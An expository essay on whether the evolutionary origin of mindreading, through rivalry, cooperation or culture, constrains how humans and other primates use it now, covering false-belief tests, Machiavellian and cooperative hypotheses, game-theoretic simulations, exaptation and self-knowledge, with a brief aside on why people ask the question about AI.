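# Whether the evolutionary origin of a social capacity constrains its later use

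## Capacities, motives and evolutionary origins

Someone who notices that a friend is afraid of losing her job can use the observation to comfort her or to talk her into a worse contract than she would otherwise have signed. The observation is equally accurate in both cases.

*Mindreading* is the ability to work out what another agent perceives, knows, believes, wants or intends. Many psychologists and philosophers also call it "theory of mind" or "mentalizing". Humans have the ability to a high degree, and some other animals seem to have parts of it. Researchers disagree about why it evolved, with some stressing rivalry within the group and others stressing cooperation. They also disagree about whether its origin affects how it is used now. One view is that an animal can use mindreading to pursue any goal it has, whatever the ability first evolved for. Another is that the circumstances in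 which mindreading evolved still influence what animals do with it.

### How psychologists test for mindreading

The best-known test is the false-belief task. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the idea in 1978, and the psychologists Hans Wimmer and Josef Perner turned it into an experiment in 1983. In *What is Mindreading?*, Spaulding describes a common version with two puppets. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the toy to a cupboard and leaves too. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks a child who has been watching where Sally will look for her toy.

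The right answer is the basket. The child knows that the toy is in the cupboard, so to answer correctly she has to distinguish where the toy is from where Sally thinks it is. If Ann had not moved the toy, a child could answer correctly just by reporting where it was, and the experimenter would not learn whether the child thinks of Sally as having beliefs. The experimenter also checks that the child remembers what happened and knows where the toy is now. Almost all children pass those checks, but most under four still get the question about Sally wrong, while most over four get it right.

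Failing the false-belief task is harder to interpret than passing it, because the task also requires a fair amount of language and self-control, and a child who understands false beliefs might fail for lack of either. Researchers therefore built versions without words, in which an infant watches an actor reach for a hidden toy. Infants of 15 to 18 months tend to look longer when the actor reaches for a place that does not fit what she believes, even if the toy really is there. Some psychologists conclude that infants already attribute beliefs. Others think that infants track something simpler or only react to novelty, and the dispute is still open.

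Passing a false-belief task shows that a child can represent a false belief, but not what she will do with that ability. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, discuss a related version of the task, in which a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one. Nearly everyone over four or five agrees that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. Yet Maxi might know that his mother likes to keep food in the green one, or the two of them might have an arrangement. People agree because the story is told so that only one answer comes to mind. Outside the laboratory, a mindreader has to come up with candidate thoughts and choose among them, relying on background assumptions picked up from other people. Apperly and colleagues complain that the field has spent forty years asking who has mental-state concepts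 and has neglected how people use them.

### Capacity and motive

A *capacity* is something an agent can do, regardless of what the agent wants to do with it. A *motive* is a state that sets a goal and moves the agent towards it. The man with the frightened friend has the same capacity in both endings of the story, but his motive differs.

People have many different motives for everyday mindreading. When Spaulding interviews a nanny, for example, she wants to know exactly what the candidate thinks. When she runs past her neighbours, she wants a rough idea of what they think with as little effort as possible. At dinner she tells her toddler that the toddler likes grilled cheese sandwiches and asked for one five minutes ago, to get the child to behave. People who feel that their group is under threat attribute thoughts that excuse their own side's conduct and incriminate the other side.

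A common laboratory measure of mindreading also separates the capacity from the motives for using it. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) describe the measure in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*. Researchers film a person in conversation, then play the film back to that person, stopping at intervals to ask what he or she was thinking and feeling at each point. Other participants watch the same film and guess, and independent coders score each guess against the person's report. Psychologists named the result "empathic accuracy", a label that Hodges and colleagues consider misleading because the scoring does not depend on why anyone wants to know. One of the earliest studies to use the method found that people were more accurate about those they found attractive, and attraction is not a particularly charitable motive. Hodges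 and colleagues think the question "Motivated to do what?" matters more than how strongly a mindreader is motivated.

If capacity and motive are separate, some people should have much of one and little of the other. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) looked for such people among 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies (antisocial behaviour together with callous, unemotional traits), 21 had autism, 23 had conduct problems without the callous traits, and 31 were a comparison group. To test what the boys could work out, the researchers used false-belief stories, including one about what a character wrongly thinks another character thinks, and animations of two triangles moving as if, for example, one were tricking the other. To test what the boys cared about, they described acts of aggression against another boy and asked each participant how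 much he would mind making the victim feel bad.

The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less concern for victims than the comparison boys did, but their scores for working out other people's thoughts were not significantly different. The autistic boys had trouble working out other people's thoughts but reported ordinary concern for victims. The two capacities therefore appear separable, although with 21 boys in a group, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that no difference exists. Findings on recognising other people's emotions are more mixed. According to the review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, several studies found no substantial deficit in callous young people or psychopathic adults, while two others found normal performance together with unusual brain activity.

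The primatologist de Waal (2008) writes in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* that without emotional engagement, taking another's perspective could lead to torture as easily as to helping.

Although capacities and motives are separate, a motive can evidently affect how well someone reads a mind, as well as what they use the reading for. Hodges and colleagues cite a study of couples in which one partner had to discuss how attractive other people were. Participants who felt this threatened their relationship became worse at reading their partners, perhaps because they preferred not to know. A poor score on a mindreading test may therefore reflect a lack of ability or a lack of interest.

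### Why a trait evolved and how it works now

"Why do people read minds?" is at least two questions. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the biologist Mayr (1961) separated them using the example of a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers to why it left and considered them all legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a northern winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the proper cues, and the screech owl nesting beside it lacks that constitution. The days had shortened past the point at which a warbler becomes ready to leave. A mass of cold air came through on the 25th.

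Mayr called the shortening days, the cold air and the bird's physical readiness the *proximate* causes, which explain how the behaviour comes about in this individual now. The winter famine and the inherited constitution are the *ultimate* causes, which explain why the species came to behave this way over thousands of generations. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the field further, into four questions, which Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, sorts into two pairs. The evolutionary questions concern a trait's ancestry and adaptive significance, and the proximate questions concern its mechanism and its development during an individual's life. A habit that every member of a species acquires in childhood may look inborn even though upbringing shaped it.

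The warbler needs only to respond to short days and cold air, without knowing about the famine. Similarly, de Waal uses the term motivational autonomy to mean that once a behaviour has evolved, an animal's motive for performing it becomes disconnected from the benefit that made it spread. In one of his examples, a honeybee that stings an intruder dies for the hive. Biologists call her an altruist, though her mood is more likely aggressive than kind. In another, animals mate without, as far as anyone knows, connecting the act with offspring.

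Suppose that mindreading evolved for deception because ancestors who could tell what a rival had seen hid their food better, ate more and left more descendants. That is an ultimate explanation, and deception is essential to it. A proximate explanation of what the same animals do might include hunger, a memory of where the food is, and a grasp of what the rival can see, but it need not include a wish to deceive. The animal wants to eat, and deceiving its rival lets it do so. Nor could a descendant inherit a deceitful purpose from natural selection, which, as Mayr insisted, does not act purposively as individuals do. To infer that an animal wants to deceive from the fact that its mindreading evolved for deception, we must also assume that selection built a motive to deceive and attached it to the capacity.

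That premise could be true. Functions are not motives, but selection can still shape motives. Sexual desire is an evolved motive even though its object is not children. Empathy, on de Waal's account, probably began with parents who responded to their young, and it still motivates people, including those who send money to the victims of a distant tsunami. Both motives now operate well outside the circumstances that produced them. Whether the evolution of mindreading produced a comparable motive is a factual question that the distinction between ultimate and proximate causes cannot settle.

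### Limit, default bias or no difference

Selection can fix how an inherited capacity is used, leave its use open, or leave it partly open. Mayr described two birds that differ in this way. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, perhaps a song sparrow's, but inherits a definite target: as soon as it is independent it seeks out other cowbirds, although it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose inherits only a capacity to acquire a target, and accepts as its parent the first moving object that it can follow. Even this capacity is not wholly open, since the object has to move and preferably also call. The possible answers about mindreading cover the same range, from fixed to open.

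The strongest claim is that the origin sets a *limit*, meaning that those who have the capacity cannot use it for certain purposes. Evidence for a limit would be an animal that reliably works out what others see when it competes for food but fails to do so in a cooperative game. The inference in the game would have to be no harder, the reward as good and the time to learn the set-up as long, and the failure would have to persist with practice. One clear success at a use the limit is supposed to rule out would refute the claim for that species. Establishing a limit is much harder, since there is always some version of the task that nobody has tried.

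A *default bias* is a weaker constraint. The owner can use the capacity for other ends, but one use comes more easily or more often. The evidence would be a difference of degree, such as children managing one use at an earlier age, or adults needing less time, less prompting or a smaller reward for it. The bias could lie in the capacity, so that the agent reads other people more accurately in one setting, or in the motive, so that the agent reads them equally well everywhere but tries less often in some settings. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, illustrates the second pattern, although its finding does not concern evolution. These boys could represent other people's mental states when the task was simple or when they stood to gain, but they were less inclined to take another person's mind into account.

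A capacity can also tilt towards one use for reasons unrelated to its origin. Hodges and colleagues suggest that accurate mindreading may tilt towards kindness because people mostly use it in situations where they need to belong. They compare it to knowing what makes plants grow, which a person could use for evil, although most deliberate growing of plants does people good. This kind of tilt comes from the situations people are in today and would exist whatever mindreading first evolved for. So a tilt counts as a bias left by the origin only if it persists when present incentives, familiarity and upbringing are equal, and if it is in the direction expected from the origin. There also has to be separate evidence of the origin, because it is circular to infer a competitive past from competitive behaviour today and then use that past to explain the behaviour.

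The remaining answer is that the origin makes *no difference* to present use. If so, an agent's mindreading should change with its goals and with what is rewarded, and show no remaining bias towards the ancestral setting. The evidence would be equal performance across well-matched settings, in a test sensitive enough to detect a modest gap. Variety of use is not enough. Spaulding's examples of the nanny, the neighbours and the toddler are good evidence against any limit that would keep adult humans from those uses, but they are also compatible with a default bias. Only a comparison of how easily or how often each use occurs could decide between a bias and no difference. The answer may also differ between species. A limit in one ape species would be compatible with a faint bias, or none, in humans.

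### Why people ask this about AI

People who talk with AI systems often find them good at picking up what a user feels, wants or wrongly believes, and many look to humans to guess what this skill will lead to. The hopeful view is that human social understanding grew out of cooperation, so a socially skilled machine will tend to be considerate. The gloomy view is that it grew out of outwitting rivals, so a socially skilled machine will also be skilled at manipulation, and perhaps inclined to it. Both views use a claim about human ancestry to predict the behavior of a system that has no such ancestry. Engineers made that system by training a network largely on text that people wrote, using gradient-based methods that adjust its numerical parameters in small steps.

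## Competitive and cooperative accounts of how mindreading arose

To explain why mindreading evolved, researchers have to identify what recurring problem it solved, who benefited and what their descendants inherited. Their accounts of humans and other primates differ on the problem and on whether descendants inherited a capacity, a motive or simply good teaching.

### Rivals who need each other

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) asked why apes are so clever. They reason impressively in laboratories, but the gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use probes to get at termites, but they seem to learn the technique by trial and error or by copying, which doesn't require much reasoning.

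Humphrey's answer was that apes have to deal with one another. Young apes take years to learn what to eat and how to get it, and they learn under the protection of a group that includes experienced elders. But group members also quarrel over food and mates. Each benefits both from keeping the group going and from exploiting the others in it, and to do both it has to predict how they will react to its actions. An animal that predicts slightly better than its neighbours does better socially and leaves more offspring, and the next generation then has to outwit those offspring. Humphrey called this a "ratchet", and thought it would probably stop only when social manoeuvring took up more time than the animals could spare.

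The ratchet is competitive, but Humphrey's account as a whole is less so. He proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together". He also compared social life to chess, but noted that a chess player only wants to win, whereas social animals partly take on their partners' goals, out of what he called sympathy.

Humphrey also suspected that people whose ancestors mostly reasoned about one another tend to treat everything as a social partner, like the gambler who keeps betting on red as if the roulette wheel would eventually give in. If so, the origin of social reasoning left a default bias in its present use. However, his examples are anecdotes, and the bias is towards social thinking in general rather than towards rivalry.

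In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted Humphrey's paper in a book with related work, and gave the idea its usual name, the *Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis*. The hypothesis covers cooperative tactics too, although people often take the name to mean that primates became intelligent by cheating one another. Byrne (2018) objects to this reading in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, because Machiavelli advised his prince to be friendly, kind and generous for as long as it benefited him. Monkeys groom unrelated companions, who later come to their aid in fights. A young monkey that wants an adult's food may scream as if the adult had attacked it, so that its mother rushes over and drives the adult away. Byrne counts both as Machiavellian because their ultimate cause is the benefit to the individual or its kin, though he adds that the means may be altruistic.

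The hypothesis is weaker as an explanation of mindreading in particular. As Byrne points out, a monkey can manage most of these tactics if it remembers who is related to whom, who outranks whom and who has helped it before. It can learn the screaming trick by coincidence, if it once screamed in earnest and then found the food unguarded. The ability also isn't found in the species the hypothesis predicts. The best evidence of mindreading in animals comes from great apes and from some crows and parrots, none of which live in especially large groups, while several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape.

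Some researchers reply that the size of a group matters less than whether it keeps splitting up and re-forming, which makes companions harder to keep track of. Chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins fit this idea. But spider monkeys also live this way and have shown no sign of mindreading, while gorillas usually live in stable groups and seem to understand others about as well as other apes do. Byrne thinks apes' unusual skill at handling difficult foods is a better clue. To learn a long sequence of hand movements from a companion, an ape has to see how the parts of the action fit together, and the same skill may give it a rough understanding of what others are doing. If so, mindreading arose partly from learning techniques, which has little to do with either rivalry or cooperation.

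### Partners, helpers and teachers

In *Cooperation and human cognition*, Moll and Tomasello (2007) accept that competition drove the evolution of primate cognition in general, but argue that cooperation drove what is distinctive about human cognition. They call this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children develop their cognitive skills by interacting with other people. On their account, the recurring problem of how to do things together favoured individuals who could commit to a joint goal, understand both roles in a task and help a struggling partner.

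Their evidence comes from comparing young children with chimpanzees. In one study, an adult began a joint task or game with each of three young human-raised chimpanzees, then suddenly stopped. None of the chimpanzees tried to get the adult to start again, even when food was at stake. In the same kinds of task, every child of 18 or 24 months tried at least once, some by taking the adult by the arm. In another study, an adult held out a basket for an infant to put a toy in, then gave the infant the basket and picked up the toy. Some one-year-olds held the basket out in turn and looked at the adult's face, but the chimpanzees never did both spontaneously.

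The comparison included only three chimpanzees, and their partners belonged to another species. It also shows how children and chimpanzees differ now, which does not establish what selection favoured. Moll and Tomasello themselves allow that cooperation may partly constitute the human skills, so that a child acquires them by growing up among people who cooperate.

Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik (2009) argue in *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* that shared care of infants leads to the evolution of tolerance and a spontaneous impulse to give. Human children grow slowly and need more food than a mother can easily provide while having further children. In species called cooperative breeders, other members of the group help to carry and feed the young, which improves the infants' growth and survival. Among primates, humans rely on such help most heavily, together with marmosets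 and tamarins (small South American monkeys). In experiments, marmosets provided food to others without getting any themselves and without anyone begging for it, and they were as generous to unrelated animals as to relatives.

Marmosets and tamarins are better at learning from others and solving problems together than their close relatives, the capuchins and squirrel monkeys, but no better at using tools or at tests of working memory. Burkart and colleagues therefore attribute the social advantage to motivation. They suggest that in the human line the same motive to help arose in apes that already had some grasp of what others see and intend. On this account, cooperation added a motive to an older capacity for mindreading.

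In *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, Planer (2023) doubts that a new motive would have been enough. He criticises a later version of the cooperative account, by Tomasello and González-Cabrera, in which infants competed with their siblings for helpers' attention, and those who were good at sharing attention with adults got more care. To share attention, two people must attend to the same thing, and each must be aware that the other is aware of her attention. That requires some ability to think about what someone else thinks about one's own thoughts, and Planer finds little or no evidence that other apes have it. His objection also counts against Burkart and colleagues, to the extent that they suppose apes lacked only the motive.

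Planer's other objection is that the infants' strategy could work only if adults already enjoyed sharing attention, and adults could hardly have evolved to enjoy it before anyone could do it. Planer thinks adults instead learned to share goals and attention first, while foraging together, where it helped to have partners who understood one another. Selection then favoured children who developed these skills early, because they attracted more care. Planer concedes that rivalry could in principle have produced the ability to think about others' thoughts about oneself, but he asks why, in that case, chimpanzees never evolved it. That is a fair question, though chimpanzees may simply have lacked something else that the ability requires.

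All of these accounts assume that mindreading is mostly genetically inherited. Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, argues instead that cultural evolution shaped distinctively human mindreading. Her main comparison is with literacy. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved genes for reading, yet literate adults have specialised brain mechanisms for reading, which they acquired by being taught. Heyes and Frith (2014), in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, suggest that infants have inborn mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behaviour, and that adults then teach them to think explicitly about minds, largely by talking about what people think and feel.

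Cultural selection needs no genetic change. As Heyes explains it, new ways of thinking arise while individuals develop, others learn them, and the good ones spread to more learners, whether or not anyone understands what makes them good. If this is right, human mindreading has two origins, with an ancient inborn part and a taught part that could be recent and could change within a few generations.

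Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, dispute the comparison between mindreading and literacy, including the claim that mindreading varies between cultures as much as reading does. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* contains a useful objection to both purely innate and purely cultural accounts. If mindreading were purely an inborn adaptation to social life, it would be odd that people in different cultures do it differently and so often get it wrong. A purely cultural account has difficulty explaining what is dependable and common across cultures.

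### How much depth each kind of game rewards

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, used simulated players to work out how much mindreading would be favoured under competition and under cooperation. They ranked the players from level 0 to level 4 by how many layers of thought they could handle. A level-0 player ignores the other player's mind, keeps count of the other's past choices and expects more of the same. A level-1 player assumes that the other is at level 0 and works out what the other has come to expect of it. A level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 0 or level 1 and has to find out which. Players at levels 3 and 4 likewise assume that the other is at a lower level than their own.

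In the competitive game, hide-and-seek, each player chooses one of two places. The seeker wins a point from the hider if they choose the same place and loses a point if they don't. In the cooperative game, which economists call the battle of the sexes, both players lose a point if their choices differ and gain if they match. Each player prefers a different option, so a match is worth two points to one and half a point to the other.

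We can see more easily why depth matters more in one game than the other if we drop the favourites and consider pure coordination, where both players get 1 for choosing the same place and −1 otherwise. Suppose Ruth chose left last time and Omar chose right. For simplicity, assume that a level-0 player expects the other to repeat their last choice, and that higher-level players judge the other's level correctly.

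Ruth and Omar are playing hide-and-seek, and Ruth has already hidden on the left once. Omar, at level 0, expects her to hide there again and looks on the left. Ruth, at level 1, foresees this and hides on the right. At level 2, Omar would foresee her switch and look on the right, and at level 3, Ruth would foresee that and stay on the left. Each step up changes the player's best choice and turns a loss into a win.

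In pure coordination, Omar at level 0 expects Ruth to be on the left and goes there to join her. Ruth at level 1 foresees this and stays where she is. Omar at level 2 knows that she will stay, so he goes left, as he would at level 0. Ruth at level 3 stays, as she would at level 1. The extra levels take more thought but lead to the same choices.

| Ruth's level | Omar's level | Hide-and-seek: Ruth, Omar | Pure coordination: Ruth, Omar |
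|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1, −1 | +1, +1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| 3 | 2 | +1, −1 | +1, +1 |

Some depth is still useful in coordination. If Ruth and Omar are both at level 0, each goes to where the other was, and they swap places forever. If both are at level 1, each stays put and waits for the other. To meet, one must stay while the other moves, and a difference of one level is enough to make that happen.

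In the full simulations, Devaine and colleagues had players learn from one another over 512 rounds, and found much the same pattern. At hide-and-seek, deeper players beat shallower ones, but by less when the gap in depth was wide, because a deep player has more possibilities to sort through and predicts less accurately. In the cooperative game, pairs of level-0 players and pairs of level-1 players did badly, other pairs coordinated well, and nobody gained by going beyond level 2. Two level-2 players succeeded because both misjudged their partners. Each had to assume that the other was shallower, so one came to believe that her partner was level 0 and the other that hers was level 1, and they behaved like an unequal pair.

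Devaine and colleagues then let the population evolve, so that types that scored above average became more common in the next generation. When everyone played hide-and-seek, level 0 died out first, followed by each higher level in turn, until only level 4 remained. When everyone played the cooperative game, the population settled at about one-third level 1 and two-thirds level 2. In populations that played both, the shallower types prevailed once the share of cooperative games passed a threshold, which was lower when players had longer to learn about each other.

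This fits what people do in laboratory games. One group of experimenters classed about 20 per cent of players as level 0, 33 per cent as level 1 and 25 per cent as level 2, with fewer at each level above. But they measured depth somewhat differently, and limited memory or attention could also explain why most people stop at level 2 or below.

The simulated partners only had to end up in the same place, so the results do not show that mindreading is of little use in cooperation generally. The partners did not teach, explain a plan or clear up a misunderstanding, the activities that matter most in Planer's account and in Moll and Tomasello's. The simulations also leave out motives. Devaine and colleagues note that in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, their simulated players choose betrayal at every level.

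### Evidence from primates and children

Humphrey ended his paper by asking for a test in which an animal had to keep adapting to a partner who reacted to it, and suggested that a computer might control the partner. About forty years later, Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, ran such a test with 39 animals from seven species, including lemurs, macaques and chimpanzees. A familiar keeper hid a piece of fruit in one hand and the animal chose a hand. A computer told the keeper which hand to use. In one condition it favoured one hand 65 per cent of the time, and in two others it played as a level-0 or a level-1 opponent. The researchers compared each animal's choices with ten possible learning rules. Under some of these rules, the animal treats the keeper's moves as intentional, which the researchers counted as a form of mindreading.

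The estimated probability that a species used a mindreading rule ranged from 0.25 in mangabeys to 0.81 in chimpanzees. It rose with brain volume (a correlation of 0.75) but not with group size (−0.22). If the demands of large groups had driven the evolution of mindreading, group size should have predicted it better than brain volume did. Devaine and colleagues instead favour the view that mindreading depends on general cognitive capacity, which may have evolved for other reasons, such as finding scattered food.

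Seven species is a small sample. The larger-brained ones were all apes, so it is hard to separate the effect of brain volume from that of other traits apes share, although the correlation remained when the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. When they compared brain volume and group size directly, brain volume's advantage as a predictor fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Group size is also a crude measure of social complexity. The result counts against a simple version of the Machiavellian hypothesis, in which bigger groups produce better mindreaders, but does not rule out subtler versions.

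The apes also played as if the keeper were trying to help them, which the researchers had not intended. They tended to repeat their choices, as one might to make it easy for a friend to find the right hand. This was a poor strategy against a computer that was trying to beat them, and the larger-brained species scored worse. The mistake was understandable, since their keepers fed them every day. It counts slightly against the view that apes use their social understanding only against rivals.

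In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) studied children to compare the Machiavellian arms race with the idea that mindreading evolved for learning from others. On that view, people who were better at working out what their elders knew and intended picked up more useful know-how. As know-how accumulated, good learners had still more to gain, so the process reinforces itself, as the arms race does.

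The study involved 280 children in Vancouver, mostly aged three to six. Each watched one adult divide four stickers between two baskets and another adult choose a basket, leaving the first with what remained. The child then took the first adult's place for four rounds. In one condition, the first adult had divided the stickers three and one, and the chooser had always taken the three. A child who used this information would divide the stickers evenly and keep two, while a child who copied the adult would keep one. Only 28 per cent divided them evenly in the first round, compared with 62 per cent of children who had not been able to see the adult's division and 91 per cent of those who had watched an even one. This changed only slightly over the four rounds.

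Children who did better on tests of mindreading showed no clear tendency to make more profitable choices, but they copied fewer of the adult's pointless gestures, such as tapping each sticker twice. Children with higher general cognitive ability copied more of these gestures. Baimel and colleagues conclude that children use mindreading to learn selectively before they use it to gain an advantage over others.

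The condition with the greedy chooser is good evidence, since the children lost stickers by copying. But the adults were also showing them how to play an unfamiliar game, and a child might reasonably think that three and one was the proper way to play. The order in which children acquire skills is at best an indirect guide to what selection favoured in their ancestors. Children can also learn from people without cooperating with them, for example by watching a rival use a trick, and Baimel and colleagues themselves include strategic tactics among the things that people learn from others.

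### What the histories predict about present use

If mindreading evolved through an arms race, we should expect people to do it more readily against a rival than with a partner, and perhaps to think more steps ahead. Byrne's broader version of the Machiavellian hypothesis gives no reason to expect this, because it includes making friends among the successful tactics. At most it suggests that animals will put more effort into reading other minds when they or their kin stand to gain. Devaine and colleagues' suggestion that mindreading depends on general cognitive capacity gives no reason to expect people to do it more readily in either competition or cooperation.

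Moll and Tomasello's history leads to different predictions for different parts of mindreading. Bettle and Rosati, in *The primate origins of human social cognition*, review evidence that many species of monkeys and apes follow others' gaze and that several understand others' goals. Understanding false beliefs and sharing attention or goals seem to be largely human. If the older abilities evolved in competition and the newer ones in cooperation, apes should mindread best when competing with rivals. Humans should be especially good at cooperative tasks such as swapping roles with a partner, but, like apes, they might still judge who has seen what somewhat better when competing.

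If Burkart and colleagues are right, the bias toward cooperation should appear in what people volunteer to do. They should often offer help and information unasked, but still be able to read a rival's mind perfectly well when they want to. If Heyes is right, the bias should depend on what people learn from their elders, so it should differ between communities that talk about minds differently and change when the teaching changes.

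Nearly all of these histories are mixed to some degree. Both competition and cooperation probably mattered, but that claim alone predicts nothing, since it is compatible with a competitive tilt, a cooperative tilt or no tilt. A mixed history becomes testable when someone specifies which ability or motive arose under which conditions, as Moll and Tomasello do. The proportions may matter too. In Devaine and colleagues' simulations, a population that played both games did not simply end up halfway between the two outcomes, because enough cooperation kept the deepest players from taking over. This result concerns how deep mindreading becomes. Devaine and colleagues gave each player a single level for both games, so a player who reached level 2 through cooperation was just as deep at hide-and-seek. They therefore assumed that the capacity would carry over to other uses, and their results cannot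 show whether it does.

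## Exaptation and the argument that mindreading can serve any goal

Devaine and colleagues assumed that their simulated players could use the same mindreading skill on partners and on opponents. Real animals may be less versatile, but many traits that evolved for one function now serve another, and mindreading may be one of them.

### How a trait takes on a new role

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, complained that some biologists used "adaptation" to mean a trait that natural selection had built for its present role, while others used it for any trait that is useful now, however it arose. Gould and Vrba wanted to keep *adaptation* for the first sense and to call a trait an *exaptation* if it is useful now but selection did not build it for its present role.

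One of their examples comes from Darwin. The skull of a young mammal has seams between the bones, which help the head pass through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only need to escape from an egg, have the same seams. Darwin concluded that the seams came from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later benefited from them at birth.

Gould and Vrba called what an adaptation does its *function* and what an exaptation does its *effect*. They called any trait that is useful now an *aptation*.

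| How the trait arose | Name of the trait | Name of its present use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection built it for its present use | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection built it for another use, and it later took on the present one | Exaptation | Effect |
| It arose without direct selection, for example as a by-product, and later became useful | Exaptation | Effect |

Their main example is the feather, though they did not insist that the history they gave was correct. *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest known bird, had a full set of feathers but a skeleton that probably allowed only the simplest flight. Feathers may therefore have first evolved to keep its ancestors warm. Larger feathers on the arms may then have helped them to catch insects, and later to fly. The black heron of Africa now also uses its wings for fishing. It stands in shallow water and spreads them like an umbrella, so that it can see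 fish in the shade. Its wings seem no different from those of related herons that do not fish this way, so the habit apparently evolved without a change in the wings. In Burkart and colleagues' account of human cooperation, a new motive similarly put an older capacity to new use.

A trait that arose for one job is unlikely to be perfect for another, so Gould and Vrba expected selection to keep reshaping a trait after it took on a new role. They called the resulting changes *secondary adaptations*. A modern flight feather is an exaptation in its basic design, but selection has since modified it for flying. If mindreading first evolved through rivalry, and cooperation later became important to survival, selection could have reshaped mindreading in the same way. Its first role might then be a poor guide to how it works now, even if we knew for certain what that role was.

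But selection can reshape a trait for a new use only if that use affects reproduction over many generations. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, point out that people often put old traits to new uses without selection. Tennis players grip a racquet with a hand that evolved long before tennis, perhaps because they enjoy the company or want to impress someone. Their motives explain the hand's new use, whereas selection adapted feathers to flight. Mindreading probably has uses of both kinds. People have looked after children and competed for mates for long enough that selection could have adjusted mindreading to both. A novelist who works out what her detective would suspect is using an ability that evolved for other purposes.

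Gould and Vrba thought the human brain had an enormous number of such uses. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had argued that people in what he called savage societies had brains as good as those of Europeans but did not use most of their mental powers. Since selection builds only for immediate use, he concluded that it could not have built the human brain. Darwin's answer, as Gould and Vrba describe it, was that selection did build the brain for some set of tasks, but so intricate an organ can also do countless unrelated things. Gould and Vrba inferred that most of what the brain now does to help us survive is exaptation. That may be true, but they did not check the brain's abilities one by one, and mindreading could be an exception.

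### Whether biologists need the word

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that every adaptation is an exaptation if we go back far enough, because it developed from something that had another use or none. The biologist Greg Mayer (2015), in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, makes a similar objection using the example of penguins. A penguin's flipper evolved from a wing, which evolved from a dinosaur's front leg. Its bones have become solid, flat and sharp-edged, and each of these changes is an adaptation for swimming and diving. Mayer prefers to call this history "sequential adaptation", and he thinks "exaptation" misleadingly suggests that something other than adaptation was at work.

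Most evolutionary biologists seem to manage without the word "exaptation". Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, counted articles in the field and found that its use declined relative to "adaptation" between 1997 and 2012. They blame the lack of a definition that clearly separates the two, since most traits are under several selective pressures at once and the balance between these keeps shifting. Historians of technology have found the word more useful. Engineers first used microwaves in radar, for instance, and someone later decided to heat food with them, so it is easy to say when the use changed. Larson and colleagues propose keeping the word for such deliberate changes.

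Buss and colleagues accept that the distinction between adaptation and exaptation may be one of degree, but still find it useful. For example, feathers have features that hold in heat and seem to contribute nothing to flight. These features are easier to understand if feathers first evolved for warmth rather than for flight.

Pievani and Sanguettoli (2020), in *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism*, reply that researchers can also test for exaptation. They describe a study that used computer models of metabolism, the network of chemical reactions by which an organism turns food into living matter. The modellers sampled random networks, requiring only that each could sustain life on one particular carbon source. These networks could typically sustain life on other sources too, although the procedure had not selected for that. An ability that meets one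 demand may therefore meet others without being selected for them. We should hope to find the same if mindreading is a general-purpose capacity, though a metabolic network is very different from a mind.

Mayer and his opponents agree that old structures take on new roles and that selection then modifies them. Mindreading could have changed in this way, whether or not we call the result an exaptation. But a trait can lose its old use as it gains a new one. The penguin's wing became so good for swimming that it no longer works for flying. A history of changing roles therefore does not guarantee that a trait can do everything.

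### Reading one's own mind

Mindreading may have gained at least one new role, which is self-knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that people know their own thoughts directly, in a way that no one else can. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge*, argues that we learn about our own thoughts with the same mindreading faculty that we use on other people. In both cases, he thinks, the faculty interprets evidence from the senses, but it has more evidence in our own case, including inner speech and mental images. In other work Carruthers has argued that the faculty evolved for reading other people. If he is right, and if self-knowledge also helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, then self-knowledge is an exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense.

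His main illustration is experiments in which people write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher university fees. The experimenter leads some of them to think they have little choice, and has others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Afterwards, the people who think they chose freely report much weaker opposition to higher fees, and some report support. Their essays are typically no more persuasive than the other group's, so they have probably not argued themselves into a new opinion. If the experimenter first asks them how important the issue is, they say it hardly matters, and then oppose higher fees as strongly as before.

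Carruthers explains this as self-directed mindreading. The writers interpret their own behaviour as a free choice to do something bad, which makes them feel bad, so they choose whichever answer makes the behaviour look better. If they had direct access to their beliefs, they would know they were lying and ought to feel worse.

A defender of direct access could reply that people have it but sometimes interpret themselves instead. Carruthers answers that nobody has given a good account of when people would do one and when the other. That is a reasonable challenge, but these experiments show only that self-knowledge can go wrong, not that we are as bad at reading ourselves as at reading others.

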